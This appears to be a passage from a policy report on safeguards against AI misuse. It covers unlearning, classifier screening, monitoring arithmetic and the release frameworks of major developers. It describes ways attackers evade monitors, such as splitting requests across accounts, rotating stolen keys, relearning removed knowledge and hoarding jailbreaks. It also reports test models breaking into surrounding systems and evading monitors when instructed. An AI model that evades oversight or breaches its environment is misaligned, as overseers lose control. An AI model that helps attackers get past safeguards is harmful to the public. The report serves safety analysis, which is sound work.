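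Unlearning tries to make a finished model forget something, usually through further training. It would be far more convenient than filtering because a developer could remove a dangerous ability after discovering it, but the knowledge tends to come back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training an "unlearned" model on public medical articles could lead it to produce harmful knowledge about biological weapons again. They concluded that the methods they tested suppress answers without erasing the underlying knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that even training on unrelated information reversed unlearning, and that some prompts could recover the knowledge without any training.

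Newer work hasn't solved the problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) again finds that training on harmless data can restore unlearned content. Shilov and colleagues compared how much biology text it took to restore a model's knowledge after different methods. It took 13 million tokens after a standard unlearning method, 85 to 92 million after filtering, and 92 million after their own method.

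For a release decision, unlearning is therefore closer to refusal training than to actually removing the ability. It may make a jailbreak harder, but a developer would still have to test whether prompts can get around it. If customers can fine-tune the model, they might restore the ability by accident.

### Skills that serve both purposes

Some abilities may be impossible to remove without damaging ordinary use. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmless and hazardous tasks in the same field share technical vocabulary, so a model represents them in similar ways in its early and middle layers and separates them mostly in the later ones. An update that damages a hazardous skill can therefore easily damage a related harmless one. Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no method that can cleanly separate two abilities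 that overlap heavily.

Cybersecurity is probably the clearest case. Even if a developer deleted every cybersecurity paper from the training data, the model could still understand code well enough to work out attacks for itself. Roland and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they measured how well their models predicted the text of such papers, not whether the models could break into computer systems.

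Filtering training data is more promising for biology. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest it suits precise scientific facts that appear in few documents. A company that removed such facts would still have to supply them to vetted scientists through a module, a database or a second model.

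Trusted access therefore fits cybersecurity better, while removal is more promising against biological weapons, where the harm is hardest to undo. Removal would also let a developer base its safety case on the model's inability instead of on safeguards. The developer could test this by fine-tuning the model on the removed material and measuring how quickly the ability returned, which is a harsher test than any prompt. But it would also have to test the model with relevant papers in the prompt, because users can supply information that even a perfect filter kept out of training.

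## Screening conversations and responding to misuse

A developer can also accept that some people will jailbreak its model and concentrate on catching them. Its safeguards can then be imperfect, as long as the developer notices when they fail and acts before the attacker finishes.

### One request through the system

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a company's server. A classifier screens the request as it arrives. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request:

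- prohibited uses, such as ransomware
- high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, which security professionals also do
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems
- harmless uses, such as debugging

Fable 5's classifiers should block the first two kinds, so this request fails. The user sees a notice, and a less capable model answers instead.

The user then disguises the request with a jailbreak that gets past both the classifier and the model's trained refusals. Classifiers also check the answer, so the user has to disguise that too. If the answer gets through, the user has the exploit, and the developer can only try to prevent further harm.

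For slower review, Anthropic has used hierarchical summarisation to find patterns across large numbers of conversations. A model summarises individual conversations and then summarises the summaries. Investigators look into suspicious accounts, ban those involved in misuse and, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, use what they learn to strengthen the safeguards. For example, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 banned accounts, reports that the company updated its classifiers and expanded its probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. OpenAI has a similar process. According to SC Media, OpenAI may block an answer, send the request to a weaker model or escalate the case, and its reviewers consider severity and repeat behaviour.

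Anthropic can review conversations later only if it keeps them, so it launched Fable 5 with the 30-day retention rule. It can keep data longer if an investigation or the law requires it.

### Reports from outside

A developer can also learn about a jailbreak from the person who discovered it. Anthropic and OpenAI run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. The agreements also don't clearly let researchers warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

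Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without such an agreement and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

As of August 2026, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports and notify every affected developer at once, much as a centre called CERT/CC has done for ordinary software since 1988. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from such a body, but a company can't retrain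 its classifiers on an attack if nobody there reads the report.

### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous a request looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. If the developer sets that score low, the classifier blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this safety margin, mentioned earlier, much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a disguise has to make a dangerous request look clearly safe rather than merely doubtful.

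Screening also interrupts legitimate users. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that programmers using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Some of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much better the classifiers have become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

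### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the fictional company from earlier receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,100 |

Although the classifier is very accurate, only about 1% of its alerts are real, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. If the company banned everyone who triggered an alert, it would ban about 100 innocent users for each guilty one. Reviewing each alert for five minutes would take about 105 people working eight-hour days.

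This is why developers use different thresholds for different responses. Blocking a harmless request only gives the user a worse answer, so a company can tolerate thousands of such mistakes. A ban or a call to the police requires much better evidence. The company could have a slower, more expensive model recheck the alerts. If that model confirmed 95% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones, people would have about 294 alerts to read, and nearly a third would be real. The second model might do worse in practice, because the harmless requests that fool a classifier, such as a security tester's, are probably hard for that model too.

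Attackers use jailbreaks to try to avoid the classifier. If they cut its catch rate to 50%, the company would see about 10,050 alerts a day instead of 10,100. The company couldn't tell from the number of alerts that half the harmful requests were getting through.

A wider safety margin might raise the catch rate from 50% to 80% but flag 1% of harmless requests. The company would stop 30 more harmful requests a day and block about 90,000 more harmless ones, or 3,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. That could be a good trade if the harmful requests are for help with a pandemic virus, but a poor one if they are for help with petty fraud.

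### Greenblatt's argument that models needn't be robust

Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, argued that a developer could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2. For biological weapons, his plan relies on five assumptions:

1. The developer hosts the model itself, and nobody has published or stolen the weights.
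2. An attacker needs many answers, probably hundreds and possibly thousands.
3. Automated monitors have at least a modest chance of noticing each harmful request, and attackers can't practise against them.
4. People check the most suspicious requests before the attacker has finished.
5. A ban is a serious setback because the developer knows who the user is.

If these assumptions are true, weak monitors can be enough. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each harmful request. The chance that all 100 go unnoticed is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%, so the developer catches the attacker about 99.4% of the time.

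The result depends heavily on how many answers the attacker needs. The developer catches the attacker 79% of the time if 30 are needed, but only 40% if ten are enough. Greenblatt doubts that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but accepts that people might disagree. A commenter on his essay objected that a superhuman model might make real progress on a weapon from one broad question, and would also attract states, which have the resources for better attacks. Someone replied that humans could check every request to a specialised biology model, but still found the prospect "pretty scary overall". The argument is therefore weakest for the most capable models, which are the ones a gate would hold back.

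The 99.4% figure also depends on each request having a separate chance of being noticed. A jailbreak that gets past the monitors once may get past them every time. If one attacker in ten had such a jailbreak, the developer could never catch more than about 90% of attackers, however many answers each attacker needed. Greenblatt proposes using several different monitors. Some would check only the question, some only the answer, and some a paraphrase, so that one trick is unlikely to get past them all. Attackers would also have few chances to find out what works, because the developer would ban them for trying.

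Some attackers still get to practise. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful techniques in a larger operation. The lab wanted training data rather than a weapon, but the case shows that the threat of a ban may not stop someone who has plenty of accounts.

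Greenblatt would make bans effective by requiring a passport or similar identification for access to a biology model, and by referring suspected terrorists to the FBI. Trusted-access programmes now have some of these checks, but in June 2026 Anthropic couldn't verify even the nationality of its ordinary users. After its five biology cases, the company concluded that vetted access was the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The argument therefore supports giving a jailbreakable model to identified users much more strongly than giving it to anyone with an email address.

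Even a 99.4% catch rate might not be enough if many people tried, because about one in 200 attackers would still succeed on average. Greenblatt proposes a condition on deployment that would apply after release, under which a developer with more than three open FBI investigations into attempted biological weapons should shut down access or make its monitoring substantially more reliable.

He also proposes a test: a red team of biologists and jailbreak experts should be unable to send about 50 varied requests without a very high chance of being caught. Most of the red-teaming results described earlier record whether a jailbreak produced an answer, not whether the developer would have noticed, so they don't show whether a 5% chance of being caught per request is realistic.

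For cybercrime, Greenblatt thought a developer could tolerate far more failures. He expected AI mainly to save hackers labour, so a developer might keep the damage below $100 million just by holding them to fewer than 100,000 harmful answers. But an AI agent can now make many requests in an afternoon, so even an attacker who needs thousands of answers may get them all before anyone has read the first alert.

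### How long misuse campaigns lasted

Anthropic's accounts of campaigns it stopped give some idea of how quickly it detects misuse in practice. The earliest case in the table comes from its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, and the others come from its September 2026 report on misuse. Some of the times show how long attackers used a stolen API key, and others show how long a particular burst of activity lasted, so not all of them run from first misuse to detection.

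| Who | Time reported | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored spies | Detected in mid-September 2025, with bans over the next ten days | Targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | About three weeks on one stolen key | Broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking an earlier victim |
| French-speaking hacktivist | A month on stolen keys | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |
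| Russian-speaking extortionist | About four days | Attacked roughly 30 AI companies, but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |
| Bird flu researcher | Several weeks | Exchanged thousands of messages about planned experiments |
| Dating-app studio in China | Two weeks of observed activity | Used over 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people |

Detection was often far too slow to prevent harm from the cyberattacks. One criminal affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. A developer that needs days to investigate can't stop attacks this fast, though it can prevent later break-ins.

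Stolen keys also make misuse harder to detect. The hacktivist's tool switched between keys so that its malicious requests blended in with the real owners' requests. Identifying customers doesn't solve this, because the developer identifies the key's owner rather than the person using it.

Slower kinds of misuse gave Anthropic more time to respond. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but Anthropic stopped it before the sites found a real audience. With the virologists' platform, the classifier blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more dangerous, and that alert prompted the investigation that exposed the whole platform. A blocked request can therefore be useful evidence even when the person asking goes elsewhere. Detection sometimes starts outside the company, as when a tip from an investigative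 group led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

These cases are a poor sample of all misuse, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it detected. Guru and colleagues report that the share of banned cyber accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026, but they acknowledge better detection may explain some of the rise. Almost none of the September cases involved Fable 5, so they may understate how well the newest system works.

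### Work spread over many accounts

Greenblatt's arithmetic is much less reassuring if the attacker has many accounts. Suppose the attacker who needs 100 answers splits the work between 20 accounts, each sending five requests. With a 5% chance of detection per request, each account has a 77% chance of going unnoticed. The developer would ban four or five accounts on average, and the attacker could finish the work with a few new ones. That detection rate would stop almost anyone with one account, but it would only inconvenience this attacker unless the developer realised that the accounts were connected.

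Large account networks already exist. Anthropic attributes one to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to help train Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the operators quickly moved to another. Novices planning an attack are unlikely to build such a network, but they can buy access from resellers who do.

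A developer can sometimes link accounts through shared infrastructure. Anthropic found that a reseller serving more than a dozen customers, including the poxvirus researcher, shared internet addresses with a banned account network. Misuse may not be visible in a single conversation. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception could not be seen in any one exchange.

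### Attackers who save their best jailbreaks

A developer's record against current attacks may also make its safeguards look stronger than they are. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that someone with a good jailbreak may do better to wait for a more capable model, since using the jailbreak now risks exposing it. The essay models the choice with two quantities. The half-life h is the time after which a jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working, and τ is the time it takes for models' capabilities to double. The expected value of waiting Δ months is

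U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second is how much it is then worth, on the assumption that each doubling of capability adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The best time to wait is

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

or no time at all if that is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. If the half-life is 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value. If it is three months, waiting gains essentially nothing.

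By this reasoning, developers can discourage attackers from hoarding jailbreaks by finding and fixing them quickly. An attacker who is saving a jailbreak leaves no suspicious conversations for the developer to find, but a researcher seeking a bounty may discover the same technique and report it.

The model is simple and probably overestimates how long most attackers would wait. Criminals may need money now, and someone could use a jailbreak sparingly today and still have it next year. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it documents no examples. It adds that, even without stockpiling, skilled attackers who currently have little use for AI may start looking for jailbreaks once AI models are good enough to be worth the effort. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that safeguards that held on one model will hold equally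 well on a much more capable one.

### Who gets to read the conversations

Monitoring works better when a developer can see more, but many companies don't want outsiders to keep their data. Some have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer deletes each exchange after processing it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safety systems for these customers check each interaction separately, but some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. Attackers can exploit this, as the virologists' platform did when it used a zero-retention service to hide its content.

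In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a possible solution, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers must set up storage they control to use it.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed its policy the next month, less than three months after introducing the 30-day rule. Its new system for large customers keeps the data on the customer's cloud infrastructure, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

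Review by the customer could work well against a rogue employee or someone with a stolen key, but it would work badly if the customer were misusing the model, so the developer has to choose carefully which customers to exempt. The temporary exemption is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's misuse report from the same month, in which the company judged data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biology.

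Even where developers retain conversations, they may delete them before anyone suspects misuse. If a developer deletes data after 30 days and nobody becomes suspicious of a campaign until its sixth week, the developer has already lost the record of how the campaign began.

### Open-weight models

None of this works for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, because the developer never sees their requests. Greenblatt says so, and he hopes developers won't publish the weights of dangerous models.

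Poor monitoring of a closed model can also make open-weight models more dangerous. A lab that collects enough of a closed model's answers can train its own model to imitate it. In Anthropic's research, the new model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects, and the original's safeguards didn't carry over. If the lab then publishes the weights, people can get some of the closed model's abilities without jailbreaking it.

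## What company policies and laws require

At the large American developers, company leaders decide whether safeguards such as classifiers, vetting or monitoring are good enough for release, under a policy that the company wrote and can change. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of these policies, but the conditions differ a great deal. Laws in Europe and California now require the largest developers to publish or document such policies, and the European code of practice also calls for resistance to jailbreaks.

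### Anthropic's gate before 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy made the release of some models depend on their robustness to jailbreaks. Once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company could release it only if it made the case that its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model for general release had to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic accepted access controls and monitoring instead.

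A single narrow jailbreak would not have breached this standard, because one lucky prompt is not a persistent attempt. But Anthropic never stated how many hours or dollars an attacker should have to spend. In October 2024, it replaced detailed lists of required safeguards with broader standards that the safeguards had to meet. This let the company adopt new defences without rewriting its policy, but left outsiders with fewer specific requirements to check.

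In May 2025, the month it introduced these safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. By that reasoning, jailbreak robustness was the policy's most important safeguard, at least against novices.

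### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful developer that paused alone might only hand the lead to careless ones. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its unconditional gate in anticipation of the problem.

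The first recommendation covers models that could help people who have basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will probably require restrictions on the model, quick detection of misuse, or both. The developer would also need a strong argument that these measures are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

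A developer could meet this recommendation even if people occasionally break its safeguards, as long as it repairs them quickly. A jailbreak that works once in 50 attempts isn't reliable, and a universal jailbreak that the developer closes within days is arguably not sustainable. Allowing time for repairs is sensible for a weapon that takes months to make, but much less so for a cyberattack that takes hours. Anthropic gives no figure for either condition, so two developers could disagree in good faith about whether a jailbreak that lasted a month would count.

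At this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the protections it introduced in 2025, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Outsiders can check the plan more easily than the recommendation because they can compare new classifiers with old ones. But the minimum is based on an earlier product rather than a level of risk. If a new model could do far more harm than Claude Opus 4, equally robust classifiers would leave more risk than before.

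Anthropic's plan and its recommendation differ more for new kinds of weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It recommends to everyone that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. The best attack in Zhu and colleagues' experiments nearly always got past the classifiers of May 2026, so those classifiers might well have failed the recommended standard unless account bans or later detection stopped the attacker.

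Anthropic has also redefined this threshold. In February it covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May it has covered models that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world able to guide a well-funded team from designing a weapon to using it. The new definition requires less damage but more ability, so it is unclear whether a model would reach the threshold sooner or later than under the old one.

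None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers people who use a model for cyberattacks. Two cover weapons, one covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one covers models that automate research. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and made wider access depend on better cyber safeguards, though these thresholds did not require it to do so.

### Who decides at Anthropic, and what rivals can change

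Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each release, though it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In each report, it has to explain why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

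The procedure is stricter if Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the danger anyway. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, must then approve the report as well. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument harder to use, but the company still gives itself permission.

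The policy requires an outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

Anthropic still promises to hold back models in two situations that depend on its competitors. First, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will hold its own models back until its safeguards match or exceed theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard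 if doing so costs no more than it cost the rival, but it doesn't commit to delaying anything in the meantime.

Neither gate applies in what may be the most likely situation, where several companies have similar models and at least one is careless. Both also depend on evidence about rivals that Anthropic says it will often lack. A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, for example if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic expects AI to double the rate of progress. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed. Whether either gate now applies may therefore depend mostly on what Anthropic's competitors do.

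Anthropic can still choose to wait when neither condition holds. Since April, its policy has included a statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The pause in general releases that Amodei defended in November shows that it sometimes does pause. But because the company has promised only to consider these pauses, outsiders can't hold it to them.

### What OpenAI means by "sufficiently minimize"

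OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

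OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability needs them during development too, and OpenAI must "halt further development" if it hasn't specified what safeguards would be good enough.

OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently". Instead, it requires an answer to every plausible known way in which users could cause severe harm, and it accepts three kinds of answer:

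- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitoring: the company stops users before they have done an unacceptable amount of harm.
- Trust: the people with access won't use the model for severe harm.

One of these can be enough, so OpenAI could release a model that people can jailbreak if it showed that monitoring would catch them in time, much as Greenblatt proposed. The standard is a limit on residual risk, but OpenAI hasn't published the limit. It suggests measuring how much effort red-teamers need to jailbreak the model, how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a red-teamer can create without detection. A regulator could turn any of these measures into a threshold, but OpenAI offers them only as examples of evidence.

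Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to deploy, but it cannot veto a deployment. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

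The clause on rivals lets OpenAI lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must still stay more protective than that rival, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. But the advisory group also weighs the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions, which require no such announcement, so rivals can affect a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

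When OpenAI published this version of the framework, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. The new version still mentions fine-tuning as a suitable test when OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights.

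### How OpenAI cleared Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so it was the first test of the stricter rule. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits for them. That day, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later.

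The main published evidence about jailbreaks compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share not refused fell by about four fifths. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with accounts it considers risky, and extended its monitoring of those users to connect several conversations. It checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked.

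OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced cyber features, which would go only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through Daybreak Blue. It was thus relying on robustness, monitoring and trust together, which is more cautious than its framework requires.

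The 91.5% is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't announce what score would have blocked the release. The figure also doesn't show whether the remaining 8.5% consists of scattered successes or comes from a universal jailbreak. It probably understates Astra's protection, since OpenAI attributes it to better training of the model itself, and separate classifiers add another layer. But on 1 September a new wave of red-teaming was still under way, even though OpenAI had already concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, reported that further automated red-teaming had confirmed the improvements.

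OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, and when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This weakens the protection against a misbehaving model more than the protection against jailbreakers.

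It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so.

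OpenAI raised its security and monitoring requirements before restarting the run, described them publicly on 18 August, and delayed the release while it tested the new protections. But it set out the standard for a Critical model's safeguards against malicious users in the same announcement where it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, so nobody outside the company could object to the standard before OpenAI used it.

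### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, to cover training as well as deployment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had already changed some of its practices, and now requires continuous monitoring whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in training or testing. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The model that broke into Hugging Face did not have this monitoring, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

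At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argued there that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it called full safety cases an aspiration. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises OpenAI's 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models and their safeguards now have to pass a safety review before they move from research to use by staff, and again before public release. OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when it needed more time to meet its standards.

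OpenAI was still using the old categories that month, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and AI self-improvement. It had therefore changed its practices considerably, apparently without publishing a replacement for the framework. Most of the changes concern containing models during training, so the standard for jailbreaks is still "sufficiently minimize".

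### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies set out their conditions for release in frameworks published in 2025. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model would reach one of these levels if, for example, it could give attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Before general release of such a model, the company had to make a safety case showing that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body had to approve that case. The company counted resistance to jailbreaks as part of the evidence but set no minimum for it.

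Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 classified models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophic outcome. If a model would help significantly, Meta rated it high-risk and would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If the model would "uniquely enable" the outcome, Meta would stop developing it. The second condition takes marginal risk into account, because a model can't uniquely enable something that attackers could already do with other tools.

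xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only one of the five to set a numerical limit. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 allowed deployment if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help that it should refuse. Unlike "acceptable" or "sufficient", this is a condition that a model can clearly fail.

The main texts compare as follows:

| Policy | Trigger | Robustness standard | Who judges | What the company holds back | Exceptions |
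|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons; two thresholds not about misuse by customers alone | Own plan: at least as robust as its first classifiers. Recommendation: hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and trust if marginal risk is central | Nothing automatically; development and deployment in two situations that depend on rivals | No unilateral commitment to the industry recommendations |
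| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Meaningful help for novices with known biological or chemical threats, or automated cyberattacks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm; robustness is one of three ways | Chief executive or appointee, on advice; board can reverse | Deployment | Lower safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | New kinds of severe threat, such as automated attacks on many hardened systems | Same phrase, applied during development too | Same | Further development until OpenAI specifies a standard, then deployment | Same |
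| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A critical capability level | Safety case shows acceptable risk | Internal governance body | General release | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |
| Meta (February 2025) | Significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, or uniquely enabling one | Risk falls to moderate | Company leadership | Release; development in the most serious cases | A model that adds nothing unique doesn't trigger the halt |
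| xAI (August 2025) | Planned deployment | Answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries | The company | Deployment | Fuller abilities for trusted parties |

xAI's limit is easy to check but doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. Suppose a test combines 50 disguises with 20 dangerous questions, for 1,000 requests in total. If one disguise works on all 20 questions and the others never work, the model answers 20 requests out of 1,000, or 2%. It passes comfortably, although anyone who knows that disguise can get every answer. A better limit would apply to the most successful technique and not to the average.

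A model's failure rate also depends on how hard the test requests are. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which would exceed xAI's limit, but OpenAI chose difficult attacks and may have tested the model without its outer safeguards. A model that is much easier to jailbreak could have a far lower failure rate if it were tested only on plain requests. In Struppek and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request but almost none of the jailbroken ones.

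FAR.AI's results also suggest that a numerical limit isn't enough on its own. A year after xAI adopted its limit, Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four leading models to jailbreak, while the models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no numerical limit, resisted jailbreaking. The effort a company puts into its safeguards seems to matter more than how precisely it words its policy, though a precise policy would still make it easier to notice when that effort falls short.

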